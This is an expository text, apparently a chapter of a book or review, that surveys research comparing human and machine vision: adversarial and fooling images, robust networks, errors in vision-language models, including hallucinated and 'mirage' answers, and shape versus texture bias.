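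Someone choosing between two labels can do well while seeing very little. Suppose 12 of the 48 labels, including "bagel", name something yellow or orange, and a viewer can tell only that a picture is yellowish. The alternative to "bagel" comes at random from the other 47 labels, of which 11 also fit the colour. The viewer can rule out the alternative in 36 cases out of 47 and has to guess in the other 11, so the expected score is (36 + 5.5) / 47, or 88%.

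Given all 48 labels, the same viewer would choose among the 12 yellowish ones and match the machine only 8% of the time. Given four labels that all fit the colour, the viewer would be at chance, 25%. The viewer never sees a bagel in any of these cases, but may share the network's sensitivity to colour. That is a real similarity, though much smaller than one might infer from the 88%.

Dujmović and colleagues then changed the wrong answers in this way. They showed 200 people ten of the 48 images, with four labels to choose from for each. For a fluorescent orange curve that the network labelled "volcano", the three alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement with the network's label averaged 49.8% when the alternatives were random and 28.5% when they suited the picture. The network's confidence stayed above 99% with all 1,000 categories available, including these alternatives.

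This contrast between the network and people is a little exaggerated. The researchers picked the rival labels by eye, so some may suit the picture better than the network's label does, and a viewer who rejects "volcano" for a better match hasn't necessarily missed anything. The network's confidence also exaggerates the contrast, because a small lead in the underlying scores can become near certainty, as with the apple labelled "iPod". But the experiment does show that the picture contained enough for the network to single out one category, and only enough for people to narrow the choice.

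The choice of images mattered as much as the choice of labels. Nguyen and colleagues had produced five images per category, and Dujmović and colleagues asked people which of the five "penguin" images, for example, looked most and least like a penguin. New participants did well above chance with the best images and below chance with the worst, although the network was equally confident about both. Selecting the images this way made some difference inevitable, but a network that classified penguins as people do should not have produced the worst images.

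People agreed with the networks no more often than chance on static evolved to fool a digit-reading network, or on new static that the researchers made for AlexNet and ResNet-18 by following the gradient. In the new set, no single image was reliably above chance. Zhou and Firestone's eight static images were made by an evolutionary search rather than by following the gradient, so a general claim about "static" would be too broad.

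These images may have exploited quirks of one network, as many metamers do, so Dujmović and colleagues tested people on 20 patterns that at least nine of ten networks labelled alike. People again did well when the alternative labels were random, but scored slightly below chance when the alternatives were competing labels. With competing labels, two networks gave the same label more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person did so only about 10% of the time. People agreed with one another more than with the networks.

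They reject poor eyesight as the main explanation, because the same algorithm produced some images that people could decipher and others that they couldn't, and other attacks rely on plainly visible changes, such as a new colour or an unusual pose. But their conclusion that people and current networks categorise objects in "fundamentally different ways" goes further than the data. The experiments show that people don't use the networks' cues in the way the networks do, but people may still use some of them.

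### Small alterations and small biases

Fooling images look strange from the start. A faintly altered photograph still clearly shows its original subject, such as a cat or a spider, so any effect the alteration has on people must occur despite what they plainly see.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) put viewers at a disadvantage by showing each photograph for only about 65 milliseconds, followed by flashing noise. They blurred the networks' input roughly as the eye does and designed the alterations to mislead ten networks at once. In the main comparison, no pixel changed by more than 32 of the 255 brightness steps, which is visible but doesn't normally change what an unhurried viewer takes the picture to show. The 38 participants pressed one of two buttons, such as "spider" or "snake".

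Any alteration might make a briefly shown image harder to recognise, so the researchers included two checks. In one, they turned the alteration upside down before adding it to the photograph, which kept its strength and texture but left it with little effect on networks. Most participants made more errors with the upright version, including 22 of the 35 who judged cats and dogs. In the other check, both available answers were wrong, and the alterations were slightly stronger, at up to 40 steps. People saw, for instance, an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and had to call it a cat or a dog. They picked the targeted animal more often than chance, which damage to the picture alone could not explain.

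The effect was small. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants, and apparently the same data. It estimates that the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the upright alterations than with the upside-down ones. When other participants judged cats and dogs with no time limit, their error rates were 13.5% and 8.9%. Veerabadran and colleagues therefore say that some of the original effect may have come from alterations that covered up useful parts of the animal.

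Their main experiments removed the time limit and used fainter alterations, of 2 to 16 brightness steps. In the most informative design, people saw two copies of a photograph, of an omelette for example, with one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They picked the copy that looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials and more like a truck in others. Because only the question changed, a general preference for the clearer or less distorted copy could not explain the result.

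Like the networks, people tended to choose the targeted copy. Averaged over all strengths, they chose it about 55% to 57% of the time, against 50% for guessing. At the faintest strength, two brightness steps, they chose it 52% of the time. A network that had not been used to make the alterations chose it 85.3% of the time.

A rate of 52% is what would result if the alteration decided 4 of every 100 choices and people guessed on the other 96, picking the targeted copy in 48 of them. Almost 400 participants were enough to detect this effect reliably, but nobody mistook an omelette for a cat. The alteration changed networks' answers, whereas it biased people's choices between two nearly identical pictures. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed people single altered images and asked what they were, people made relatively few errors even at the greatest strength.

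People may share the networks' bias because the alterations contain real information about the category. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which networks trained only on adversarial images classified ordinary new photographs well. It also describes how networks became less vulnerable but also less accurate when their training images lacked the fragile features. Faint patterns that people mostly ignore may thus be real regularities in photographs of cats. Veerabadran and colleagues likewise attribute the shared bias to subtle statistics of natural images rather than to any likeness between a network's layout and the brain's.

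The experiments gave some evidence that the kind of network matters. When people directly compared an alteration made with a transformer and one made with a convolutional network, they clearly preferred the transformer's as the more cat-like. Its alterations tended to follow the edges in the photograph. But in separate trials measuring how far each kind biased people, the scores were 52.5% and 51.5%, too close to tell apart, so how two models rank can depend on how people are tested.

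### Alterations that change what people report

Robust training made metamers easier to recognise, and it has a much larger effect on adversarial images shown to people. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used a robust ResNet-50 to alter photographs of animals. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine categories, including dog, frog, bird and crab.

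The researchers limited the size of the alteration, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes to all pixel values, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. At a size of 30, alterations designed to disrupt the original category succeeded about 90% of the time. When alterations targeted a particular new category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. At the same size, neither alterations guided by an ordinary ResNet-50 nor blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal had a targeted effect on people. The robust network's alterations were therefore much more efficient than fading one animal into another.

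Longer viewing, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference. The method also worked on photographs from the internet and social media, where 55% of answers matched the target.

These alterations are small by some comparisons and large by others. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart on this scale, and random noise of size 30 doesn't stop people from recognising objects. But a change of 30 is ten times the limit used to train the robust network. Spread evenly, it would be about 20 brightness steps per pixel value, more than the strongest alterations in Veerabadran and colleagues' main experiments.

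Alterations that large, when made with the robust network, can add visible parts of the new animal to the picture. A viewer who then reports a frog may be right, since the picture now contains a recognisable frog and no longer shows a real scene. Elsayed and colleagues foresaw this problem and used alterations too weak to change which category an unhurried viewer would choose. Gaziv and colleagues' result is therefore strong evidence that people and the robust network use many of the same cues, but weaker evidence that people make the network's mistakes.

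The match was also incomplete, because people needed alterations about twice as large as a second robust network did before their answers changed as often. How efficiently a network guided alterations depended on the strength of its robust training. Of the versions tested, the one trained with a limit of 3 was the most efficient, ahead of those trained with limits of 1 and 10.

### Making images easier to recognise

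*L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a robust network could also help people identify images correctly, rather than mislead them. The study altered photographs to raise the network's score for the correct category. People saw each animal for 17 milliseconds and chose among 16 kinds. They were right 75% of the time with the original photographs and up to 84% with the enhanced ones. Standard tools for improving contrast and lighting made no significant difference to accuracy, although they changed the pixels more.

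The researchers then taught people unfamiliar categories, such as four species of moth. One group trained on random photographs. The other started with easy photographs, chosen by the network's score and enhanced, and moved gradually to ordinary ones. Everyone took the same test on unaltered photographs.

| Training | Moths | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |
| Random photographs | 47% | 38% |
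| Enhancement only, fading over time | 58% | 45% |
| Easier photographs only, in shuffled order | 58% | 45% |
| Easier photographs and enhancement | 60% | 47% |

The learners' gains were on unaltered photographs, so the enhancement must have drawn their attention to features of real moths and lesions. For example, it enlarged the distinctive wing spots of one moth species. Learners also did better on a third task, telling benign from precancerous colon tissue. But choosing easier photographs helped as much as enhancing them, and combining the two was not significantly more accurate than either alone, although it was faster.

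Talbot and colleagues warn against using the method in medical training for now. Strong enhancement turned benign moles into smooth, nearly identical blobs, which hides how much real moles vary. Most of the skin photographs showed pale skin, so the enhancement might also teach people to expect melanoma to look as it does on pale skin.

### What the choice of test decides

Networks that can be used to guide people's answers can still classify other images differently from people and from each other. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports a test with 1,008 images, each made so that two models favoured opposite categories. People chose between the two labels without knowing where the labels came from. Each answer matched only one of the two models, so a model that classified the images as people do would have matched more answers than the others.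 Instead, all four models matched about 50%. For 17 other models, mean agreement with people was 67.3%, compared with 81.3% between one person and another. People evidently saw something consistent in these images that the models captured only in part.

Such percentages are hard to compare across experiments with different numbers of options. The correction that put ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 level, (agreement − chance) / (100% − chance), gives a rough share of answers that blind guessing can't explain:

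| Test | Agreement | Chance | Beyond guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, 2 labels (Zhou and Firestone) | 74% | 50% | 48% |
| The same images, 48 labels | 10% | 2% | 8% |
| Ten of those images, random rivals (Dujmović and colleagues) | 49.8% | 25% | 33% |
| The same ten, competing rivals | 28.5% | 25% | 5% |
| Faintest alterations, pairs (Veerabadran and colleagues) | 52% | 50% | 4% |
| Alterations from a robust network (Gaziv and colleagues) | 60% | 11% | 55% |

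The corrected figure is still too high when people can make informed guesses, as the viewer who saw only yellow did. Even so, for one set of ten pictures, it drops from 33% to 5% when only the wrong answer choices change. The networks and the participants' eyesight were the same in both conditions, so neither figure measures how similar human and machine vision are.

People and networks share some image cues, but how many depends on the model, the pictures and the question asked. Robust networks share more cues with people than ordinary networks do, at least for common animals, and some images that a network classifies with near certainty contain nothing that people can use. A viewer's remark that a wrong label "makes sense" is therefore a reasonable lead in explaining a particular machine error. It still needs to be tested, first by checking whether viewers prefer that label to plausible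 alternatives, and then by changing the suspected cue in the image to see whether the network's answer changes.

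## Locating visual errors in vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about an image in ordinary sentences. Suppose someone shows it a dog facing right, asks which way the dog is facing, and gets the answer "left". Either the encoder lost the direction, or the language model received it and failed to use it. Researchers had the same dispute over whether errors came from HOG features or from the detectors that used them. Now the component that uses the features is a language model with billions of weights, which can also produce a fluent answer from the question alone.

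### From image patches to visual tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector for each token and passes the sequence of vectors through its layers, where self-attention lets each position draw on earlier ones. To add images, engineers turn each patch of an image into a vector of the same length as the token vectors.

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, describe the usual construction. The encoder produces a vector vᵢ for each patch, and a small network called the connector maps it to the length that the language model uses:

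pᵢ = connector(vᵢ)

Each pᵢ is a visual token. The language model receives the n visual tokens followed by the m vectors for the words of the question:

p₁, …, pₙ, e₁, …, eₘ

A CLIP encoder with 14-pixel-wide patches divides a 336 × 336 pixel photograph into a 24 × 24 grid, producing 576 visual tokens.

The connector can be as simple as one linear map. For nine of their models, Krojer and colleagues trained only a three-layer connector, using photographs with long captions, and kept the encoder and the language model frozen. These language models had learned only from text, yet their captions averaged 6.0 out of 10 when scored by an automatic judge, compared with 8.5 for a finished product, Qwen2-VL-7B. An error can arise in the encoder, the connector or the language model, though most research has compared the encoder with the language model.

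### Image pairs that CLIP barely distinguishes

Tong and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case that the encoder is a source of visual errors in *Eyes Wide Shut?*. They looked for pairs of images that differ plainly to people but lie close together in the feature space of CLIP, the encoder that most open vision-language models used. People can't compare every pair in a large collection, so the researchers instead used DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text. They kept pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, and called them CLIP-blind pairs.

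They then inspected the pairs and wrote 300 questions about the differences in 150 of them, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. In the resulting test, MMVP, a model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images. Guessing between two options would score 25%. A model that can't distinguish the images, and so answers "left" both times, would score zero.

People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly, or about 92% of the pairs if their errors were independent. LLaVA-1.5, a widely used open model built on CLIP, answered 24.7% of the pairs correctly. Only GPT-4V and Gemini did better than guessing, and GPT-4V was more than 50 points behind people.

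Those scores date from late 2023. Newer tests show large gains, but they use different problems, so their scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. On three groups of tasks in *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 35% and 60%, GPT-5 between 42% and 71%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro between 66% and 84%. Nobody outside the companies can replace only the encoder in these models, so the scores don't show which part improved.

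Tong and colleagues had more evidence for open models. They sorted the differences into nine patterns, including orientation, counting and viewpoint, and tested CLIP without a language model by having it match two images to two descriptions. A CLIP model with 428 million parameters matched 19.3% of the pairs, and one with 5 billion matched 33.3%. Larger models and more data helped mainly with two patterns, colour and the state of an object. LLaVA-1.5 tended to fail on the same patterns as CLIP, with a correlation above 0.7. That correlation is only just significant with nine patterns, and some patterns may be hard for any model.

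The search for pairs is also limited because it compares one CLIP summary vector per image, while LLaVA receives a vector for every patch. Two images with similar summary vectors can have quite different patch vectors. A good readout might even separate the images using the summary vectors alone, since two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are still √(2 − 2 × 0.95), or about 0.32, apart.

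Tong and colleagues got more direct evidence by changing the encoder. When they mixed DINOv2's features into the original LLaVA, its MMVP score rose from 5.5% to as much as 18.7%, but it got worse at following instructions. When they instead interleaved the two encoders' visual tokens, the score reached 16.7% without that decline. For the newer LLaVA-1.5, interleaving raised the score only from 24.7% to 28.0%.

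Their results also suggest that some of the errors come from outside the encoder. The original LLaVA and LLaVA-1.5 both used CLIP at the same resolution, and scored 6.0% and 24.7%. LLaVA-1.5 had a newer language model and more training examples. Changes outside the encoder raised the score by 18.7 points, more than DINOv2 did in any of the experiments. But 24.7% is about what random guessing would score, so LLaVA-1.5 may have stopped giving the same answer to both images without becoming better at choosing the right one.

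### Retraining the encoder to rebuild the image

If the encoder loses details, an obvious remedy is to train it until someone could rebuild the image from its features. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation*, compare four methods of doing this. All of them use the encoder's output z to guide a generative model. With a diffusion model, the researchers add noise ε to a photograph, let the model predict that noise with z as its guide, and adjust the encoder to reduce

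‖ε̂(z) − ε‖²

where ε̂(z) is the prediction. A vector that records more about the photograph makes the noise easier to predict. Unlike inversion, this training changes the features rather than the picture.

Reconstruction alone can damage the encoder in other ways. GenHancer, an earlier method, reduced the accuracy with which CLIP's features grouped ImageNet photographs by category from 53% to 26%. Han and colleagues therefore added a comparison, in which the noise predicted from a photograph's features should be close to both the true noise and the noise predicted from an altered copy, but far from the noise predicted from other photographs. With their method, this accuracy rose to 66%.

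The table shows how well each retrained encoder matches images to descriptions on its own, and how well LLaVA-1.5 does when built on it. POPE tests whether a model claims to see objects that aren't there, by asking if a named object is in the image. The table gives results for its hardest version.

| Encoder | Encoder alone | LLaVA-1.5 on MMVP | LLaVA-1.5 on POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, 336 pixels | 20.0% | 24.7% | 84.2% |
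| DIVA | 25.2% | 31.3% | 84.6% |
| GenHancer | 29.6% | 30.7% | 84.6% |
| un²CLIP | 30.4% | 31.3% | 85.4% |
| Han and colleagues | 31.1% | 31.3% | 85.8% |

A rise from 24.7% to 31.3% means 47 correct pairs instead of 37. People score an estimated 92%, so the best retrained encoders closed about a tenth of the gap with human performance. Han and colleagues' encoder brought gains of 2 to 8 percentage points on the other tests of visual detail. It improved from 20% to 73% on colour, but only from 0% to 13% on orientation, and it did not improve on the relative positions of objects.

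DIVA's encoder matched eight fewer pairs than Han and colleagues' did, yet LLaVA-1.5 scored the same with either. If the encoder were the only source of error, the better encoder should have helped more. This evidence is weak, because with 150 pairs the sampling error is about 4 points. Han and colleagues also used only CLIP's summary vector as the guide, so the patch vectors that LLaVA receives changed only indirectly. Training the patch vectors to support reconstruction would be a fairer test of how much the encoder contributes to LLaVA's errors.

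### Invented objects in captions

A vision-language model may describe a person in a photograph that contains none, an error researchers call hallucination. Cho and Kim (2025), in *Revisit What You See*, asked whether the right information is still available when a model hallucinates.

The researchers had Qwen2.5-VL-7B describe 500 photographs from the COCO collection, whose labels list which of 80 kinds of object each photograph contains. In 176 of the captions, the model named at least one object that was not there. At each word of the captions, they recorded the highest score the model gave to any object in the photograph and the highest it gave to any absent one. They then removed the visual tokens, fed the model the same captions word by word, and recorded the scores again.

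| Words measured | Visual tokens | Real objects | Absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All words, all captions | present | 24.49 | 20.24 |
| | removed | 21.83 | 22.66 |
| All words, captions with an invented object | present | 24.42 | 21.74 |
| | removed | 21.73 | 23.88 |
| Only the invented words | present | 32.00 | 36.44 |
| | removed | 30.26 | 35.23 |

Cho and Kim call these figures probabilities, but they are almost certainly raw scores. For over a third of the invented words, the 50 best alternatives included no real object, which is hard to reconcile with an average probability of 32%.

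Even in captions with an invented object, real objects led absent ones on average when the visual tokens were present, and absent objects led when the tokens were gone. The visual tokens therefore carried information about what was in the photograph, and the language model was using it. But most words in those captions were not errors, so the averages mainly describe how the model works when it is right.

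At the invented words, absent objects outscored real ones even with the image, because the model always wrote the word with the highest score. The size of the shift caused by the image is therefore more informative. Over all words in these captions, the visual tokens shifted the scores towards real objects by 4.8 points, from 2.15 behind absent objects to 2.68 ahead. At the invented words, the shift was only 0.5, from 4.97 behind to 4.44 behind. Cho and Kim blame the language model's tendencies, such as predicting objects that often occur together in text, but the numbers would look much the same if the encoder had represented that part of the photograph poorly.

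Cho and Kim then changed how the model picks its next word. For each word, their method finds the visual token whose own word scores best fit the current candidates, and uses that token to adjust the choice. In tests on models of six sizes from three families, captions named objects more accurately. The method left the encoder and all other weights unchanged, so the errors it corrected did not require a better encoder.

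### Repairing weak features

A language model may also add to the visual information it receives from the encoder. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) tested this with parts of animals and people. A patch showing a cat's ear may contain only a triangle of fur, so recognising it as an ear depends on the rest of the cat.

The researchers took 2,840 labelled parts from 567 photographs and gave them to LLaVA models built on CLIP. At each layer of the language model, they converted the vector at each patch's position into scores for every word in the vocabulary and found the rank r of the right word, such as "ear". The score for a vocabulary of V words is

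1 − log r / log V

In a ranking of 32,000 words, first place scores 1, tenth place scores 0.78 and hundredth place scores 0.56. Each part takes the score of its best patch. The average score was about 0.8 or higher, which means roughly eighth place or better.

They then blocked self-attention between the part and the rest of the image. Blocking it only in the language model barely lowered the score, so CLIP had put most of the information into the patch. Blocking it in both CLIP and the language model made the score collapse. When they blocked it only in CLIP, most of that drop disappeared, especially in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, because the language model gathered the missing context from other patches.

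The researchers had created this weakness themselves, and the missing context was still available in neighbouring patches. A language model can't recover a detail that none of the visual tokens contain. Still, the result explains how a model built on CLIP can do well on tasks that CLIP's features seem too weak for. It also means that a missing label at one patch doesn't by itself show that the encoder caused an error.

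### Answers with no image

Sometimes neither account fits, because the answer did not come from the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from visual questions in 20 subject areas and put the questions to models such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time, without expressing any doubt. With additional instructions of the kind common in tests, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. Asadi and colleagues call such an answer a mirage. The model invents the whole image, rather than adding a false detail to a real one as in an ordinary hallucination.

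The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose several kinds of medical image without providing the images, 200 times for each kind. Its invented answers described diseases more often than normal findings, and the diseases included heart attacks and melanoma.

Mirages can also be correct. Asadi and colleagues calculated a "mirage score" by dividing each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. A model that gets 60% without images and 80% with them scores 75%. Across four models and six common tests, the average score was 70% to 80%. Some of this is luck. With four options per question, random guessing would get 25% right, which would give a model that gets 80% with images a mirage score of 31%. But luck can't explain why a small text-only language model, which they trained on questions about chest X-rays, beat the leading vision-language models and the average radiologist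 on new questions from the same test. It used only the wording of the questions and the patterns in the answers.

GPT-5.1 did worse when it was told the image was missing and asked to guess than when it answered as if the image were there. A test that asks models to guess therefore underestimates how much they can get from the text.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the training objective. Training rewards a model for assigning high probability to the right answer. Let A be the answer, Q the question and V the image. The most that a model can lose by ignoring the image is

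H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer, in bits. Suppose 95% of the training photographs of bananas show yellow ones and the rest show green ones. Someone who knows only the question "What colour is the banana?" has 0.29 bits of uncertainty left, and someone who also sees the photograph has none. Ignoring the image then costs just 0.29 bits per question, compared with 1 bit if the two colours were equally common. And if every training question comes with its proper image, nothing in training penalises a confident answer to a blank one.

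Ahmed and colleagues added the missing cases by showing models each question with its proper image, a black image, a wrong image of the same general kind and an unrelated image. They trained the models to decline in the last three cases. Across 15 training runs on ten models, the mirage rate on these invalid images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%, and black images no longer produced any mirages. General refusal training did not have this effect.

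These runs changed only the connector and small additions to the language model, leaving the encoder frozen. The CLIP-style features already contained enough information to identify a blank or unrelated image, so the original fault lay in how the models had learned to use them. But this is an easy distinction, and the result does not show whether the same features record which way a dog is facing.

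The training caused one model to wrongly decline to answer between 3.5% and 25% of questions with a valid image, across four runs. Most of the remaining mirages occurred when the image was the right kind but the wrong one, such as another patient's X-ray. Two human annotators disagreed about 46 of 140 of these cases, so some of the errors may be labelling errors.

### Looking for mirages inside the model

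A model may also ignore an image that is present, and the answer alone can't reveal this. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of it in the activations of two open models. They counted an answer as mirage-like if the model gave nearly the same answer, in similar words, without the image, and as not mirage-like if the model instead objected that the image was missing. They reworded questions slightly to collect pairs of answers about the same image, one of each type.

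They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to distinguish the two types from the activations h inside the language model:

probability of a mirage = σ(w·h + b)

where w and b are learned and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Guessing would be right half the time. For questions about X-rays and other scans, the probes were right 75% of the time in the smaller model and 72% in the larger one. When a probe received both answers of a pair and only had to say which was which, it was right at least 96% of the time. The probes found no signal in the encoder or the connector.

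This result is weak evidence that the encoder is not at fault, because the design could hardly have shown otherwise. Both answers in a pair concern the same image, and an encoder that never receives the question produces identical features for both. The labels are also uncertain. If a model correctly guesses "pneumonia" without an X-ray and then finds pneumonia in the real one, the second answer counts as mirage-like because it matches the first, even if the model used the image.

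Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from patterns in the text, and in the other, it builds an internal representation of an image that isn't there. If they are right, removing giveaway clues from test questions would stop only the first kind. Testing the hypothesis would require changing the supposed internal image and checking whether the answer changes.

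### Words as the rendering

Researchers can turn the encoder's features back into a picture, as they did for SigLIP, but the picture doesn't show how the language model interprets those features. To see this, many now render each visual token as words.

The simplest method compares a visual token with the vector for every word in the language model's vocabulary and lists the closest words. Another method, the logit lens, treats the token's vector at some layer as if the model were about to produce the next word of its answer from it. Takishita and colleagues used the logit lens to score animal parts. Both methods compare the token with isolated words or pieces of words, but a word's meaning often depends on its sentence. In "building with many stories", the word "stories" means floors, yet its vocabulary entry is the same one used for fairy tales.

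Krojer and colleagues' method, LatentLens, compares visual tokens with words in context:

1. Run about 3 million image captions through the language model and store the vector of each word at eight layers, up to a limit for common words. By then, the vector reflects the words before it.
2. Run a photograph through the vision-language model and take the vector h of one visual token at any layer.
3. Find the stored vectors r with the highest cosine similarity to h, and return the five closest words with their captions.

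For a patch on a church tower, the result might be "clocks" from the caption "stone tower with gold clocks".

GPT-5 judged whether at least one of the five words fitted the patch, something else in the image or a related idea. Its judgments agreed substantially with people's on 1,020 examples. On average across 15 models and all the layers studied, GPT-5 judged that 68% of visual tokens had a fitting label with LatentLens, compared with 32% with vocabulary vectors and 24% with the logit lens. Among finished models, the rates ranged from 86% for Molmo-7B to between 33% and 35% for two larger models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B.

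Part of the advantage may come from the source of the words. Image captions often contain words such as "sky", "man" and "tree", which fit many photographs by chance, while a vocabulary also contains word fragments and punctuation. The choice of candidate words made a large difference in Cho and Kim's results. With the full vocabulary of 151,665 entries, the best word for a visual token named an object in the photograph 2% of the time. With only 176 object words, it did so 40% of the time for the same tokens. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that their captions may influence the judgements.

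LatentLens also showed that visual tokens entering the first layer most resemble words that the language model has processed through 8 to 16 layers. This helps explain why the unprocessed vocabulary vectors match visual tokens so poorly. A low score from the older methods was therefore weak evidence that the encoder had failed.

The captions act as a prior, much as photographs do for a trained decoder. The word "gold" may come entirely from the stored caption, and the tower in the photograph may have black clocks. A label can also hide the details that MMVP tests. The word "dog" fits a dog facing either way, and "apples" fits three apples or five. A reconstruction could show the direction and the number, if the features contain them. But a label shows whether the model represents a white disc as a clock or a plate, while a blurred reconstruction leaves viewers to supply their own answer.

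Krojer and colleagues say they did not study whether the labelled information affects the model's answer. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues, 2026) examines this question in Gemma 3-4B. The researchers used transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and imitate what part of a layer does to its input. Each layer's transcoder has 40,960 features, of which 64 are active at a time. The researchers traced a word in the caption back to particular image patches by adding up how much each active feature raises the word's score.

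To check the result, they removed the ten patches that mattered most. In their examples, the word's probability fell further than when they removed patches chosen with sparse autoencoders. For the question "What is 20 + 30?", where the photograph was irrelevant, removing patches changed almost nothing. They also tried to predict hallucinations from the shape of these traces, using 150 answers. Given one hallucinated and one correct answer, their classifier ranked the hallucinated one as more suspect about 68% of the time. A random classifier reached 55% on the same small set, so the traces are far from a reliable way to detect hallucinations.

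### Diagnosing one wrong answer

The tests below use the example of the dog that faces right and the model that answers "left". The first two work on any model, and the others require access to the model's internals. Each test has to be repeated several times because models generate their words partly at random.

1. **Remove the image.** Ask the same question with a black image and with no image. If the answer is still a confident "left", the model may be answering from the question alone, and the language model is the main suspect. The proof is incomplete, since the model could reach the same answer by two routes.

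2. **Mirror the photograph.** The right answer is now "left". If the model switches to "right", the direction did reach the answer and the model attached the wrong word to it, so the encoder is not to blame. If it says "left" again, the direction was lost or ignored somewhere.

3. **Test the encoder.** Collect photographs of other dogs, with their mirror images, and train a simple classifier to tell left from right using the frozen encoder's patch vectors. If it works on new dogs, including this one, the encoder kept the direction. If it fails, try a more powerful classifier before blaming the encoder.

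4. **Test the connector.** Train the same kind of classifier on the visual tokens. If it worked before the connector and fails after it, the connector lost the direction.

5. **Follow the direction through the language model.** Train classifiers on the activations at the point where the model is about to answer. If the visual tokens contain the direction and these activations don't, the language model failed to pass it on. The labels from LatentLens are useful here too. If the patches on the dog's head have the label "tail", the model may have confused the two ends of the dog.

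6. **Reverse the direction inside the model.** If the classifier for a visual token computes w·h + b, with positive values for "right", replace h with

   h′ = h − 2(w·h + b)w / ‖w‖²

The classifier's result changes sign, for example from 3 to −3, while everything at right angles to w stays the same. This change applies to every token that covers the dog. If the language model answers "left" for the original photograph and "right" for the altered tokens, it uses this information but interprets it backwards. If its answer stays the same, it probably ignores the information or uses a different trace of the direction that the classifier missed.

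7. **Try the repair.** Keep the encoder frozen and train the connector and language model on questions about direction, as Ahmed and colleagues did for missing images. If the model then answers correctly for new dogs, the encoder's features were good enough all along. If it doesn't, replace the encoder with one that passes the third test, repeat the same training, and see whether the error goes away.

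## Comparing human and machine recognition fairly

Researchers can reverse a direction inside a model to see whether its answer changes, but they can't do that to a person. Comparisons of people and machines therefore rely mostly on the answers both give to the same images. In the best-known comparison, one image showed a cat with an elephant's skin.

### A cat with elephant skin

In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the outline and the fur both indicate a cat, so a correct answer doesn't show which of the two a network used. To separate these cues, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, started with 160 photographs of objects, ten from each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle, and 48 pictures of textures such as elephant skin. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly. They then made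 1,280 cue-conflict images using style transfer, which repaints one picture in the texture of another.

People saw each image for 0.3 seconds, followed by a noise pattern, and clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions asked them to click on the category they saw and told them there was no right or wrong answer. Answers that named neither the shape's category nor the texture's did not count. The share of the remaining answers that named the shape is the shape bias:

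shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50, trained on stylised images | 81% |

For the cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%. The next two most probable classes were a lemur and a black swan.

The last row of the table comes from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped to identify the object. The network's design therefore doesn't force it to prefer texture. A network needs to learn little about overall shape to classify ordinary photographs. In the same study, a network that could use only patches 9 pixels wide had the right ImageNet category among its five best guesses 70% of the time. When the researchers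 trained and tested this design on the stylised images, the figure fell to 10%.

Training ResNet-50 only on stylised images lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both sets, with a final round on ordinary photographs, brought it to 76.7%, slightly above the original.

### Larger datasets and newer models

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on cue-conflict images and 16 other sets of unusual pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. Vision transformers had a higher shape bias than most convolutional networks. Among the networks with robust training, shape bias rose with the strength of that training. But stronger robust training also made networks worse at recognising noisy or otherwise degraded photographs, and turning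 the images by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%. A network can therefore prefer shape, as people do, without recognising images like people in other respects.

According to *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), CLIP training, which uses text as well as images, also raises the shape bias of vision transformers but not of convolutional networks.

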